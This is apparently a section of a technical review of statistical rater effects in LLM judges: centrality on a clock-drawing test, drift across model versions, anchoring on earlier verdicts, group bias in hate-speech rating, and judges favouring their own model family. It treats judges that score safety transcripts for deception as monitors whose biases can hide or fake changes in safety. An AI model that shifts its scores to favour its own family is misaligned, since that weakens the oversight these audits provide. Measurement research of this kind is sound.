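A consistent rater can also have a low infit. Ten of the 12 raters were AI models, and in Song and colleagues' study of the same writing tasks, AI raters disagreed about particular texts far more than humans did. A statistical model fitted to such a noisy panel predicts a lot of scatter, so a steadier rater gets a low infit whether or not it avoids the ends of the scale. In the journal version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring*, Jiao, Song and Lee (2026) also caution that the sample is too small to rank the AI models.

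### The clock-drawing study

Comparing AI scores with human ones level by level gives more direct evidence. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Clock Drawing Test, which helps screen for cognitive impairment. A patient draws a clock showing 11:10, and a rater scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The study used 597 drawings from a US survey of older people, 97 at level 0 and 100 at each of the other levels. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored them using a written rubric.

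GPT-5 came within one level of the human score 92% of the time, about as often as a vision model trained on drawings from the same survey (91%). But it scored 57 of the 97 level-0 drawings as 1, and 60 of the 100 level-5 drawings as 4. Gemini scored only three of the level-5 drawings as 5.

These errors don't prove centrality by themselves, because any wrong score for a drawing at level 0 or level 5 must be closer to the centre of the scale, even if the mistake is random. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with the trained vision model, which faced the same limits. GPT-5 made errors towards the centre on 34.0% of the drawings and the vision model on 25.6%, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

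However, GPT-5 made more errors overall. The study's average errors imply that it gave the wrong score to roughly 57% of the drawings, compared with about 41% for the vision model. About 60% of the errors were therefore toward the middle of the scale for both models, so GPT-5's higher rate of inward errors may mostly reflect its lower accuracy.

The number of end scores GPT-5 gave is better evidence. Of the 200 drawings that humans had scored 4 or 5, 100 got a 5 from humans but only 48 got one from GPT-5. Of the 197 that humans had scored 0 or 1, 97 got a 0 from humans but only 36 got one from GPT-5. If GPT-5 had only confused neighbouring scores, its errors in the two directions would have largely cancelled out in these counts. The vision model's scores had nearly the same distribution as the human scores.

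Moving GPT-5's scoring thresholds could correct its scores at the bottom of the scale, but not at the top. GPT-5 gave a 0 to 34 of the drawings at level 0 and to only two at level 1, so it could tell the levels apart but its threshold for a 0 was too low. At the top, it gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings at level 5 and to 26 at level 4. Zhang and colleagues take the 26 as a sign that GPT-5 can award top scores and that its problem is a scoring habit rather than poor perception. But a judge that gives top scores to the wrong drawings isn't distinguishing the levels as the human raters did, and a new threshold wouldn't fix that.

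Adding 30 scored drawings to GPT-5's prompt, five for each level, raised its accuracy at level 5 from 22% to 52%, but at level 0 only from 35% to 41%. The researchers also replaced the prompt's medical language with an instruction to assess image quality, to test whether the medical language made the model cautious. Accuracy at level 5 fell to 5%, so caution about diagnosis is an unlikely cause of the shift toward middle scores. GPT-5's scores shifted the same way on drawings from a separate group of Thai patients.

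Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn centrality from the human ratings developers train them on, though the clock study didn't test this. The explanation is plausible. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, treat centrality and severity as common distortions in such ratings, and Jin and Eckes cite a study in which an automated essay scorer reproduced the centrality in its training scores.

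The harm from centrality depends on where the threshold lies. The study's screening rule counts a score of 3 or below as a sign of impairment, so moving a 0 to a 1 doesn't change the result, but moving a 4 to a 3 raises a false alarm. GPT-5 raised false alarms on 19% of the drawings that humans had scored 4 or 5, GPT-5.4 on 55%, Claude on 69% and Gemini on 72%. Centrality alone probably doesn't explain the highest rates, because a judge that moved every score 30% closer to the midpoint of 2.5 would still give a true 4 a score of 3.55, which rounds to 4. The models with the most false alarms were probably also severe, meaning that they scored drawings too low in general.

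### Regression to the mean in the essay audit

Errors in human reference scores can make an accurate judge seem to avoid the ends of the scale, an effect called regression to the mean. An essay can be in the top fifth of human scores because it is excellent or because its marker was generous, and a judge without the same generosity will score the second kind lower. Similarly, a judge will score some essays in the bottom fifth higher because their markers were harsh. In Sunkavalli's audit of Portuguese essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth and 216 points below it on the strongest fifth. Some of this pattern could be regression to the mean rather than the judges compressing the scale.

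Its size depends on the reliability of the reference. Suppose a proportion *r* of the variance in the human scores comes from real differences in quality, and the rest is random error. Among essays with human score *H*, the average true score is then

mean + r(H − mean)

if the relationship is a straight line. With an *r* of .7, a judge that gave every essay its exact true score would appear to shrink all distances from the mean to 70%, just like the invented central judge.

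The English essays allowed a better test, because two trained raters had scored each one independently. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by the first rater's score and compared the judges with the second rater. Only the first rater's errors affect which group an essay falls into, so the selection affects the judges and the second rater alike. If a judge doesn't compress the scale, the gap between its scores and the second rater's should stay about the same across groups.

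| Essay task | Range of scores | Median slope of the judges | Result | Judges' average distance below the humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 5 points | −0.72 points | Compression in all 11 judges | 24% of the range |
| Set 2 | | | No compression | 14% |
| Set 7 | 12 points | −3.28 points | Compression in all 11 judges | 31% |
| Set 8 | 25 points | +2.04 points | Reversed | 8% |

Regression to the mean therefore can't explain all the compression. Compression isn't a fixed property of the judges either, because the same 11 judges produced all four results. Sunkavalli treats the Portuguese figures as upper bounds.

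Severity is another possible explanation for the compression, which was greatest on the tasks where the judges were most severe (last column, averaged from the audit's severity figures for each judge). A severe judge can lower a good essay's score much further than the score of an essay already near the bottom of the scale, so its scores cover a narrower range even if it isn't avoiding the ends. With only four tasks, the pattern could be a coincidence, but it is a reason to check severity before blaming centrality.

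A developer could avoid much of the problem with noisy references by writing some safety transcripts with flagrant misbehaviour and others with none. If the judge gives 7s to the transcripts with misbehaviour and 3s to those without, errors in the reference are unlikely to be the cause.

### The choice of rating scale

The range of the scale also affects how a judge spreads its scores. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models and 12 graduate students score 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which falls if two sets of scores differ in average or spread. Agreement between the average model score and the average human score was .853 on the 0–5 scale, .805 on 0–10 and .840 on 0–100. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the number of available scores doesn't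 explain the differences.

No scale was best for every task. Agreement was highest on 0–10 for MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and on 0–100 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. With 0–10 scoring, the models' average scores differed from the humans' by 8% of the scale for MT-Bench and 11% for sentence similarity, yet the intraclass correlation was lower for MT-Bench (.57, compared with .88). Scores for the MT-Bench answers were close together, so even small errors obscured the differences between them.

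In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity. They used four scales and three prompt lengths, and converted all scores to a 1-to-7 scale. The judges' average scores were usually close to the human ones, with a mean deviation of 0.11 points. But changing only the scale shifted a judge's average toxicity score by up to 0.93 points.

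Most of that instability came from the −3 to 3 scale, on which judges overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the judges read zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. A zero converts to a 4 on the 1–7 scale, so a harmless sentence that gets a zero lands in the middle. This misreading can be mistaken for centrality at the bottom of the scale, and longer prompts that explained the numbers reduced it.

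Errors for individual sentences were smaller on the 0–1 and 0–100 scales than on the two coarser scales (0.44 points against 0.55), but one of the coarser scales was the troublesome −3 to 3 scale. Average bias, the study's main measure, can't reliably detect centrality because the errors cancel out if a judge overrates harmless sentences and underrates toxic ones by the same amount.

A judge may also favour particular numbers whatever they mean. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers reverse the scale, convert the scores back and check whether they differ from the original scores by more than ordinary repeats do. If a judge tends to write 7 on a scale from 1 to 10, its 7 on the reversed scale converts to a 4, and the mismatch reveals the habit. The test would miss a judge that shrinks every score towards the midpoint, 5.5, because the shrinkage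 is the same in both directions.

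## Drift: when the same judge stops scoring the same way

Human raters drift, scoring the same response differently over time, because they get tired, gain practice or adjust their standards to the work they have been reading. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-Time Feedback on Rater Drift in Constructed-Response Items*, followed essay raters on California's Golden State Examination through five successive periods and found that their severity moved toward the group average. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, analysed scores from the 2002 Advanced Placement English literature exam and found that some raters' accuracy changed as scoring went on, while others began to use the score categories differently.

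### Which causes apply to an AI judge

A model with fixed weights that reads each response in a fresh context scores the thousandth response by the same process as the first. It doesn't tire or learn from earlier responses, though random sampling may make its scores vary from call to call. Its scores can still drift if the provider changes the model or the software that runs it, if someone edits the prompt, or if earlier scores get into the judge's context.

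Changes to the model or the prompt tend to be sudden, and they affect every later score. In a panel of human raters, one person may become harsher while another becomes more lenient, so some of the drift cancels out. When an evaluation uses a single AI judge, there are no other raters to offset its drift.

Even changing the score format can shift a judge's severity. Sunkavalli had 11 judges give some of the Portuguese essays one overall score instead of five criterion scores. Severity shifted by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, with some judges becoming harsher and others more lenient.

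### Earlier scores in the context

Some systems send rejected work back for revision and show the judge its previous score when the work returns. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested how seeing the earlier score affects the next one. Eight judges scored 20 texts (summaries, code reviews, creative writing and answers to factual questions) from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

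Each judge scored each text under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. The second prompt also mentioned that the text was a revision, and the third added an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew the earlier score at random from below 4, so it carried no information about the text. They made 100 calls for every combination of judge, text, condition and temperature, and got 185,271 valid scores.

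Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores with the full record than with none. The average fell by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but by only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude's acceptance rate dropped by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14.

It is less clear what in the record caused this. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.00 with no record, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with the full record. An earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9, so the judge seems to have reacted to the fact that the earlier score was a fail, not to how low it was. On one of the summaries, though, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score. Every earlier score was below the pass mark, so the experiment can't show whether a high earlier score would raise the next one.

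Seeing an earlier verdict can also make a judge less likely to correct a mistake. Kapetanovic and colleagues took 222 samples from a messaging-compliance system, all wrongly labelled by a previous classifier. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of them when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did. On another 219 samples, inserting a wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the record solved the problem for these 219 samples, where its accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label. The same warning didn't help with the summary scores, where the full record lowered GPT-4.1's average by 0.43 points without the warning and by 0.46 with it. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63. The warning also made the judge less severe, raising its average from 4.25 to 4.50 when there was no record to disregard.

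Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving irrelevant records out of the prompt where possible. Similarly, if a safety team uses a cheap judge to flag transcripts for a stronger one, it should leave the first judge's score out of the second judge's prompt, because seeing that score makes the second judgment less independent.

A scored example can also be useful if it is the same for all the responses being compared. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a method that shows the judge one scored example from a different query and has it score four candidate answers against that example.

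### Five version changes in the essay audit

Sunkavalli's 12 judges included five pairs of older and newer models from the same provider, all of which scored the same 977 Portuguese essays. The table gives the change in average score on the 1,000-point scale and each version's agreement with the human reference.

| Change of judge | Change in average score | Correlation with human scores | Weighted kappa |
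|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | .51 to .51 | .32 to .36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | .51 to .53 | .36 to .25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | .55 to .56 | .36 to .35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | .47 to .50 | .18 to .33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | .50 to .53 | .38 to .38 |

To check that these shifts were not due to chance, Sunkavalli used a permutation test. If two versions were equally severe, the sign of the difference between their scores for an essay would be arbitrary. He flipped the signs at random many times and each time recorded the largest shift across the five pairs. All five real shifts exceeded the 99th percentile of those values.

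The shifts had no consistent direction, even within one model family. Claude Sonnet became 45 points more lenient with one update and 133 points harsher with the next. A developer therefore can't predict the effect of an update from the effect of the previous one.

Sunkavalli had predicted "silent drift", in which severity changes but weighted kappa stays within .02 of its old value. None of the five pairs met that standard, and kappa clearly changed in four. A change in severity can change kappa because the formula for kappa includes the gap between the judge's average and the human average. Sonnet 4.6 moved away from the human average and its kappa fell, while Nova 2 Lite moved closer and its kappa rose.

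A large shift can still leave agreement unchanged. Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the human reference and Llama 4 averaged 40 below it, but both had a kappa of .38. Correlation was even less informative. It rose slightly when Sonnet became 133 points harsher, so a team monitoring only correlation would have seen a small improvement.

In all five cases, the new model had a new name, so a careful user would know about the change. To detect unannounced changes, Sunkavalli had every judge score 12 fixed essays at temperature zero at the start of data collection, at the change of day and at the end. These checks revealed that the provider had withdrawn access to Claude Sonnet 4, but no unannounced change in the scores used for the table. Data collection was too short to show how stable a hosted model is over months. The shifts in the five cases may come partly from new serving software rather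 than new weights.

### Rescoring a set of anchor essays

A team can measure the effect of a version change by having both versions score the same responses. Sunkavalli tested this with small sets of anchor essays:

1. Choose 20 essays and keep them fixed.
2. Score each one three times with the old version and average the results.
3. Do the same with the new version.
4. Subtract the old average from the new one for each essay, which gives 20 differences.
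5. Test whether the mean difference is further from zero than chance would explain.

The last step is a paired t-test. With *n* essays, a mean difference of *d* and a standard deviation of the differences of *s*, the statistic is

t = d / (s / √n)

With 20 essays, a value beyond about ±2.09 is significant at the 5% level. Subtracting one version's score from the other's for each essay removes the differences in quality between essays, which would otherwise hide most shifts. The test doesn't require human scores, since it only compares the judge with its earlier version, but correcting the new scores to a human standard does require them.

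In the audit, *s* ranged from 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair, so the smallest significant mean difference with 20 essays is between 22 and 49 points. This explains why the test detected four of the five version changes in at least 86% of simulated trials but was unreliable for the 19-point change in Opus. With about 100 essays, it detected the Opus change 99% of the time. When nothing had changed, it gave a false alarm in 4% to 6% of trials.

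Monitoring kappa instead was less efficient. It detected the 133-point Sonnet change 77% of the time with 20 essays and 93% of the time with 50. Users also can't tell from a change in kappa whether the judge has become harsher or milder, or by how much.

The paired test can also miss drift, because it measures only the average difference. If a new version of the judge gives a 7 to transcripts that used to get a 9, and a 3 to an equal number that used to get a 1, the mean difference is zero even though the judge has developed strong centrality. Plotting the differences against the old scores would reveal this.

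A safety team would also need anchor transcripts that contain real misbehaviour, and would have to test each criterion separately. With Petri's 38 criteria and a 5% false-alarm rate, about two would appear to have shifted even if none had, so the team should use a stricter threshold or retest any criterion that appears to have shifted. It should also score the anchors in advance, because nobody can collect a model's scores after the provider withdraws it, as happened with Sonnet 4.

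### Whether a newer judge is a better one

A developer might accept a shift in scores after an upgrade because they assume the new judge is more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this assumption with eight judges. Four were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and four were successive MiniMax releases (M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7), so the study compares making a judge larger with moving to the next release.

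The judges answered questions from four datasets with human labels. On three of them, they picked the better of two replies. Yang and colleagues used those three datasets to compare each judge with the next one in its line, which gave 18 tests. Each test used only the examples that just one of the two judges got right, and checked whether either judge got significantly more of them right than the other.

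After correction for the number of tests, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters improved accuracy significantly, and only on two datasets. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, accuracy rose from 46%, slightly worse than guessing, to 62%. On PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, the 32-billion-parameter model (77%) was no more accurate than the 1.7-billion one (78%). No step between MiniMax releases changed accuracy significantly, or by more than 2.2 percentage points, on any of the three datasets.

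The more accurate judges were less biased on LLMBar but still showed some bias. Qwen3 1.7B changed its verdict in 32% of cases when the two replies swapped places, and MiniMax M2.7 did so in 14.7%.

These results are compatible with Sunkavalli's large shifts. Two releases can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about many individual examples. Choosing between two replies also can't reveal a change in severity, because the change affects both replies and cancels out. So the fact that Yang and colleagues found little change between MiniMax releases doesn't mean a developer could swap one for another in an audit that uses scores from 1 to 10.

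A more capable model doesn't necessarily have good judgement about safety research, either. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and for which the researchers reported strong confidence. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were among the best models on general agentic benchmarks.

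Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. With only 92 pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the benchmark can't rank the models reliably. It does show that a strong general model can fall well short of experienced researchers on this task. Choosing between proposals is quite different from scoring a transcript for deception, so a developer would still have to test a new judge on labelled transcripts.

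### Separating drift from a change in the targets

When the average deception score falls between two safety reports, the new target may be more honest or the new judge may be more severe. With *T* for the average true score and *s* for severity, as before, the change in the average observed score is

change in X = change in T − change in s

The two published averages give only the left side. Suppose last year's model averaged 3.0 for deception with the old judge and this year's model averages 2.4 with the new one, which looks like an improvement of 0.6. The developer then has the new judge rescore last year's transcripts, and they average 2.3. When the same judge scores both models, this year's model is 0.1 worse.

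Sunkavalli's Sonnet result implies that if Sonnet 4.5 scored students' essays one year and Sonnet 4.6 scored equally good essays the next, the students would seem to have declined by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores. The same share of a 1-to-10 scale would be about 1.2 points. On most of Petri's criteria, a fall of that size would look like progress in safety. Meridian Labs' advice to compare runs rather than rely on absolute scores therefore works only if the judge stays the same.

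When developers revise an evaluation, they should restate old results along with new ones. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI changed the hallucination rate in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% within hours. The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4%. The cause may have had nothing to do with a judge, but comparing Astra's revised rate with Sol's original one would have put the gap at 10.2 percentage points instead of 7.4.

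OpenAI (2026) also updated some of the alignment evaluations in Astra's system card in September and added Astra's results on the new versions. Readers can use Astra's results on both versions to compare them. A developer that replaces a judge could similarly report one model's scores from both the old judge and the new one.

Rescoring old transcripts holds the target's behaviour fixed, so it can't detect changes in how the evaluation elicits that behaviour. If a developer upgrades Petri's auditor as well as the judge, the new target may behave worse only because the new auditor is better at provoking it. To check this, the developer would have to run the new auditor on the old target too. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) addresses a similar problem in systems where several models see each other's answers. It separates how those answers can change what a model writes from how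 they can change a judge's rating of it.

A change in what people take the rubric to mean is harder to classify. Suppose an old judge counted only false statements as deception, and a new one also counts leaving out an important fact. If the rubric was always meant to include omissions, the new judge is more accurate and the old scores were too low. If the definition has only now been widened to include them, the true scores have changed, and neither judge was wrong under the rubric of its day. In either case, the developer needs to rescore the old transcripts under the new definition before comparing the old and new reports. The pattern of score differences can help identify such a change, because a shift in severity affects nearly all the anchor transcripts, whereas a new reading of "deception" mainly affects those with omissions.

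## Differential rater functioning: different standards for different groups

Differential rater functioning occurs when a judge's severity depends on the group a response belongs to, whereas drift is a change in severity over time. For example, a judge might mark English learners' essays lower than equally good essays by native speakers.

### The rater-by-group term

To measure the effect, an analyst adds one term to the many-facet Rasch model:

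ln(P_k / P_k−1) = θ_i − δ_c − s_j − τ_k − b_jg

Here b_jg is the extra severity of judge *j* toward group *g*, in logits. If it is 0, the judge is as severe toward the group as it is in general. If it is positive, the judge gives the group lower scores than its general severity predicts.

In an invented example, three judges score the same transcripts from two model families for deception. The table gives their averages.

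| | Family A | Family B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Judge 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Judge 3 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

Judge 2 scores both families one point lower than Judge 1 does, which is ordinary severity. Both judges rate Family B two points more deceptive than Family A, which may be a real difference between the families. Judge 3 matches Judge 1 on Family A but scores Family B 1.5 points lower than Judge 1 does, so its severity depends on the family.

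A criterion can also be harder for one group whichever judge applies it. Suppose a rubric rewards targets for showing their reasoning, and one developer hides its models' reasoning from users. Every judge will give that developer's models low scores on this criterion, and replacing the judge wouldn't help because the fault is in the rubric. Test designers call this differential item functioning. The statistical model must include a criterion-by-group term to capture it.

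### What the term is measured against

Judge 3 may be too lenient toward Family B, or Judges 1 and 2 may both be too harsh on it. We can't tell which from the scores, for the same reason that we can't tell from them whether a whole panel is severe. If all the judges share a bias, their scores look the same as they would if the groups really differed.

Analysts usually use human scores as the reference, so the estimated term is the judge's group bias minus the humans' group bias. Suppose human raters are biased by one logit toward calling posts in African American English offensive. An unbiased judge will then appear biased by one logit in the opposite direction, and a judge that shares the human bias will appear unbiased.

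Human raters apply different standards to different groups. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews two studies by Maarten Sap and colleagues. In one, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. In the other, annotators became less likely to label a tweet offensive when they learned its likely dialect.

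Matched pairs don't require human scores. A researcher writes two versions of a response that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as dialect, and checks whether the judge scores them equally. The test works only if both versions have the same meaning and quality.

### The hate speech study

Sachdeva and Boudol estimated rater-by-group terms for nine AI raters, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. They used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people had rated 50,070 social media comments. The corpus has ten questions about each comment, ranging from its sentiment and respectfulness to whether it calls for violence or genocide.

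For the group analysis, Sachdeva and Boudol chose 5,990 comments that each had at least four human raters, at least 75% of whom agreed on which group the comment was about. The comments covered 14 groups, defined by gender, race or ethnicity, religion, or sexuality. Each model rated each comment once. Because human ratings fixed the scale, each group term measures a departure from human standards.

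In this study, a more severe rater is less likely to call a comment hateful. On a separate set of 70 comments with more than 200 human ratings each, all nine models were less severe than the median human. Across a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe, with a correlation of .52.

Of the 126 rater-by-group terms (nine models by 14 groups), 82 were significant. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than the human scale predicted, and most did the same for comments about Jewish people. The models generally flagged comments about gay people less readily than predicted. The more capable models generally flagged comments about Black people less readily than predicted, while the less capable models all flagged them more readily. Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 had the largest number of significant terms.

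The result for Muslims has at least two possible explanations. Similar safety training may have made the models especially sensitive to anti-Muslim comments. Or the human raters may have underrated how hateful these comments are, which would make all nine models look too quick to flag them, since all are compared with the same human ratings. The human scale corrects for each rater's overall severity but not for leniency toward hatred of a particular group. An error in the human ratings alone can't explain why the models split over comments about Black people, because it would shift every model's result in the same direction.

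Differences in how the AI raters answered each question may also have affected the group terms. The AI raters were generally more reluctant than people to say that a comment dehumanised its subjects or called for violence or genocide, but all nine were more willing to apply the overall label "hate speech". One comment described violence against disabled people. About 88% of both humans and AI raters called it violent, but 75% of the humans and only 11% of the AI raters called it genocidal. If comments about one group are more extreme than the rest, reluctance on the extreme questions could look like leniency toward hatred of that group. The model with group terms has no rater-by-question term to separate this reluctance from leniency.

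### Odds ratios, and why significance is not size

Sachdeva and Boudol report each group term as an odds ratio, e^b. Dividing a model's usual odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers by this ratio gives its odds for that group. Suppose a model is equally likely to choose "agree" and "neither" when it judges a borderline comment by its usual standard. An odds ratio of 1.25 for the group lowers its chance of choosing "agree" over "neither" from 50% to 44%, and a ratio of 0.80 raises it to 56%.

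The 82 significant terms show that the effects are common but not that they are large. Sachdeva and Boudol count a term as significant at p < .1, so about 13 of the 126 would be significant by chance if no model had any group bias. Chance therefore can't explain 82, and a joint test of all the terms confirms this. But each term is estimated from roughly 530 to 8,000 ratings, enough for small effects to be significant. With 8,000 yes-or-no ratings split evenly, an odds ratio of about 1.04 would be significant, which moves a 50% chance by only one percentage point. With 530 ratings, the odds ratio would have to be about 1.15.

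For scale, GPT-5.4's overall severity on the 70 comments was −0.18 logits and Llama 3.3 70B's was −1.27, a difference that corresponds to an odds ratio of about 3. Replacing one model with the other would change how readily a platform flags comments about every group.

### Disordered answers and reversed questions

The study also found that the AI raters did not use the five answers as an ordered scale on the most extreme questions, which were about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The thresholds should rise from one answer to the next, because it should take a more hateful comment to earn "strongly agree" than "agree", but on these questions the thresholds followed no general order. When a threshold is lower than the previous one, the answer between them is never the most likely one, however hateful the comment is.

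This was hard to see in the agreement statistics. On the violence question, the AI raters' Krippendorff's alpha was .76, higher than the humans' .70. Human raters had disordered thresholds too, which is why the genocide question had already been reduced to two answers in the corpus.

Question order also affected the ratings. Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the prompt so that genocide came first and sentiment last, and treated the two orders as groups. Most models became more severe, meaning less likely to flag content as hateful. The change was statistically significant only for the four least capable of the nine models (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5). Their odds ratios ranged from 1.31 for MiniMax to 1.84 for GPT-OSS. A ratio of 1.84 would reduce a 50% chance of the more hateful answer to 35%, a much bigger change than one would expect from a barely significant group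 term.

### Model families as groups

In safety evaluation, the groups that matter most may be model families. If judges overrate models from their own family, a developer that audits its models with its own judge will get inflated results. Higher ratings for a judge's own family are not enough to show this bias, because a strong family's answers are better and should be rated higher.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured how misleading this test is. Judges from four open-weight families compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge compared answers it had written itself. Each comparison divided one point between two families, so the average share that judge family *j* gives candidate family *c* is

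P_jc = 0.5 + q_c + f_jc

where *q* is the candidate family's strength and *f* is the judge's particular preference for it. Both average to zero across families. The simple test takes a judge's share for its own family and subtracts its average share for the other three. Since the other three strengths must sum to −*q*, their average is −*q*/3, and the same holds for *f*. The result is 4/3 × (q + f), which mixes favouritism with quality.

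Awuni and colleagues instead compare judges on the same candidate family. They take the share a family gets from its own judge and subtract the average share it gets from the other three judges. The strength *q* cancels, leaving 4/3 × f. The simple-test figures below for Llama and Gemma are calculated from the published shares.

| Candidate family | Share from own family's judge | Share from other judges | Simple test | Corrected test |
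|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | .620 | .544 | .160 | .076 |
| Llama 3.1 | .542 | .509 | .056 | .034 |
| Gemma 2 | .543 | .459 | .057 | .084 |
| Yi 1.5 | .497 | .421 | −.004 | .076 |

The simple test mostly measures how good each family's answers are (the two correlate at .95), so it makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi fair. The corrected test finds the same favouritism in both. Dubois and colleagues' grader-by-target term serves the same purpose in a regression. Neither method can detect a preference that the whole panel shares.

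To check for that, Awuni and colleagues added human verdicts on 248 comparisons to their regression, and the estimate of favouritism hardly changed. But the two annotators agreed only moderately, so their verdicts could have missed smaller differences in quality.

Judges may favour answers from their own model family because the text is familiar. On average, judges gave tokens in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other answers. When Awuni and colleagues added this measure of familiarity to the regression, the family effect fell by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because good answers may also be easier for a judge to predict.

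The effect is modest but large enough to change results. A panel in which one judge shared a model family with one of the two candidates reached a different outcome from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. The true preference could be stronger than the table shows, because a pair counted as a tie if the judge changed its verdict when the answers were swapped, which happened in 55% of pairs. All the models date from 2024 and none is proprietary, so the figures may not apply to current judges.

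Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to prevent favouritism. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), several models ranked answers to medical questions, and each ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Removing the names reduced this bias by only about 8%. Qwen ranked its own answers higher than the others did, even though its answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Counting only how often a judge chose itself would not have revealed this bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports self-preference in all the judges it tested on tasks with images, strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and weak in GPT-4o.

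On difficult questions, a judge may choose its own wrong answer over a correct one because it cannot tell which is right, and this can look like favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures self-preference as how much more often a judge chooses its own wrong answer than a wrong answer from an equally capable model.

### Three judges of psychological safety

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, tested whether judges favor messages from their own model family on a safety task. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 messages in scripted conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. All three then scored all 3,000 messages from 0 to 5 on six criteria, using the same prompt. This crossed design holds message quality constant across judges, so any difference between two judges'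 averages comes from how they score.

Gemini flagged far fewer failures than the other two judges. "Boundary safety" in the table means not encouraging the user to become dependent on the AI.

| Messages flagged as failures | Gemini | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary safety | 5.4% | 28.6% | 19.5% |
| Crisis handling | 9.7% | 26.7% | 30.8% |
| Advice safety | 1.5% | 4.1% | 15.3% |

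These rates cover messages from all three families, so they are evidence of Gemini's general leniency rather than favouritism. Gemini's scores for its own messages are evidence of favouritism, as they averaged 4.14, compared with 3.16 from the other two judges. Keeman and Keeman call this a self-preference premium of 0.99. Claude and GPT-5.4 mini each scored their own messages 0.12 below the other judges' average.

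The premium still includes Gemini's general leniency. To remove it, we need the difference between each judge's scores and the other two judges' scores on other families' messages, which we can calculate from the published averages.

| Points above or below the other two judges | Own messages | Other families' messages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +0.99 | +0.56 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.1 |
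| Claude | −0.12 | −0.89 | +0.8 |

By this calculation, Claude favours its own family more than Gemini does. Claude scored its own messages slightly lower than the other judges did, but the gap was much larger for other models' messages.

Even the differences in the last column may not be favouritism. Gemini gave other families' messages about 4.8 out of 5, so it had little room to be lenient there. The other judges rated Gemini's messages well below the rest, so a judge equally lenient toward all families would have had the most room to raise scores on those messages. Claude's figure has a similar weakness, because much of Claude's harshness fell on Gemini's messages, where scores were furthest from the ceiling. A Rasch model with a family term would handle this better than averages, because it expresses severity in logits rather than score points.

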